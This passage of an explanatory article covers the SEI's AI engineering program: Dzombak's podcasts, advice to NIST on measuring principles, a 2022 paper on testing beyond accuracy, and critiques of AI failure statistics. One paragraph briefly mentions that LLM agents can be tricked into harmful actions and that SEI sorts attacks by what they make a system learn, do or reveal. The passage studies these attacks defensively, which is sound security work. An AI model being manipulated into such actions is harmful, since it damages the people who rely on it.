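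In the SEI podcast *AI Workforce Development* (May 2021), Dzombak and Jay Palat discussed how organizations can hire and train people for AI, and linked the growth of that workforce to the need for an AI engineering discipline. In another podcast that year, she and Carol Smith discussed AI readiness, which is whether an organization has the problem, data, staff and decision processes it needs to use AI well. An agency with talented data scientists may still not be ready if no one has the authority to act on their model's results.

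She also advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as it prepared a framework for managing AI risks. Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) told the agency that organizations must be able to measure principles such as fairness and accountability to put them into practice. They suggested criteria like those of a maturity model, which grades how well developed an organization's practices are. The SEI had become known in software partly for such models. For accountability, an organization could show that it has a documented governance structure that assigns responsibility by role. This is easy to check, but it mainly measures paperwork, because an organization can write down who is responsible and still hold no one to account when something goes wrong.

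### Testing beyond accuracy

The 2022 paper with Turri gives more specific advice than the talks do on what AI engineers should do differently. Turri and colleagues ask teams to consider what they want to learn from a test, what practical obstacles they face, where the biggest risks are, what their metrics mean, how they will handle scale and complexity, and how they will look for bias and other unintended behavior.

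Many models give a confidence score with each answer, but users can rely on that score only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If only half of those answers are right, users who trust the score will take more risk than they realize.

Other problems come from treating testing as a single stage at the end. Turri and colleagues imagine a service that plays old songs on spoken request. Its developers test it on middle-aged and older people, and it works well for six months. Then teenagers start to use it, and its accuracy falls. The model hasn't changed, but the developers' assumption about who would use it is now wrong. They have to notice the change, collect new speech samples and decide whether the service should work equally well for everyone. Testing therefore has to continue after deployment, and sometimes the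 team has to reconsider the problem it set out to solve.

The paper also has a section on obstacles within organizations. For example, testers may not have access to the training data, which makes it hard to know which biases or weak points to look for. This seems especially relevant to defense, where separate companies and agencies may handle different parts of a system and secrecy can limit what they share.

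### What the program had shown

The white papers "state the open questions we see in the field", Dzombak said in remarks that Edwards quoted. She also said that organizations that apply the pillars from the start of design are "more likely to build systems that achieve mission outcomes". This prediction is plausible but would need testing, for instance by comparing similar projects that did and did not follow the approach. She reported no measured outcomes in her October talk. The 2022 paper proposes questions and illustrates them with other people's cases, but includes no experiment of its own.

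The SEI's main evidence that AI needed better engineering was that so many projects failed. It advertised an April 2021 webcast with the claim that about 85% of AI projects never get from concept to implementation. In September, it promoted a question session with Dzombak and Gaston by asking why most AI deployments fail. These are different problems, since a project that never reached implementation was never deployed. Some projects may also have been canceled for good reasons. A team that follows the advice to look for a simpler solution, finds one and drops its AI project adds to the 85%. A high failure rate also does not show that poor engineering is the cause, because projects fail over budgets, office politics and weak demand too.

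The AAAI symposium could have helped fill this gap. Its organizers, with Dzombak as the contact, invited papers on new tools and practices, as well as case studies of AI failures "due to lack of engineering principles or tooling". Such case studies can show in detail how a failure happened, but they are poor evidence of how common that cause is, because the organizers specifically asked for failures that had it.

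The SEI's ideas reached researchers elsewhere. *A Case Study on AI Engineering Practices* (2023), about the development of an automated stock trading system, uses the SEI's definition of the field and mentions ODNI's funding. It also quotes Fritz Bauer's 1968 description of software engineering as the use of "sound engineering principles" to get reliable software economically. Software engineering was also a goal before it had proven methods, so the lack of results in 2021 does not count heavily against AI engineering, though it does mean that the program's early claims were mostly hopes.

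### AI engineering since 2021

A remark Dzombak quoted in the October talk is clearly out of date. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg had said there was a sense that AI would transform industries and replace people, "but we're not anywhere near that point". By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still direct and review much of that work, but the transformation of at least one industry is well underway.

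Agents built on large language models make some of the SEI's 2021 concerns more pressing. They can take actions as well as give answers, so tricking one may do more damage than tricking a system that only labels images. By late 2025, the SEI had published a white paper reviewing research and real cases on the security of such agents. According to a 2026 SEI job advertisement, the institute's Secure AI Lab still sorts attacks by whether they make a system learn, do or reveal something it shouldn't.

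The SEI credits its recent work to researchers other than Dzombak. In a blog post on SEI's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering* page, David Schulker, Matthew Walsh and Emil Mathew recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in complex systems. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then map which people and machines control what. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take, omit or mistime it, and how that could happen. The method can find dangers even when every component works. For example, a vehicle detector might issue a correct alert just after its operator has turned to another screen, a problem that a test of the detector's accuracy would miss.

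The institute has also worked on detecting when changes in the data undermine a classifier, the problem the imagined music service had. In 2025, the SEI invited papers on engineering safety-critical AI systems for another AAAI symposium. Its March 2026 podcast, *Maturing AI Adoption*, was about how organizations can make their use of AI more consistent.

Carol Smith, a former colleague of Dzombak's who wrote the human-centered white paper with her, now leads human-centered research in the SEI's AI Division. In a recent SEI podcast, Smith and Brigid O'Hearn, who leads the SEI's work on software modernization policy for the Department of War, discussed the disciplined engineering needed to get AI to troops.
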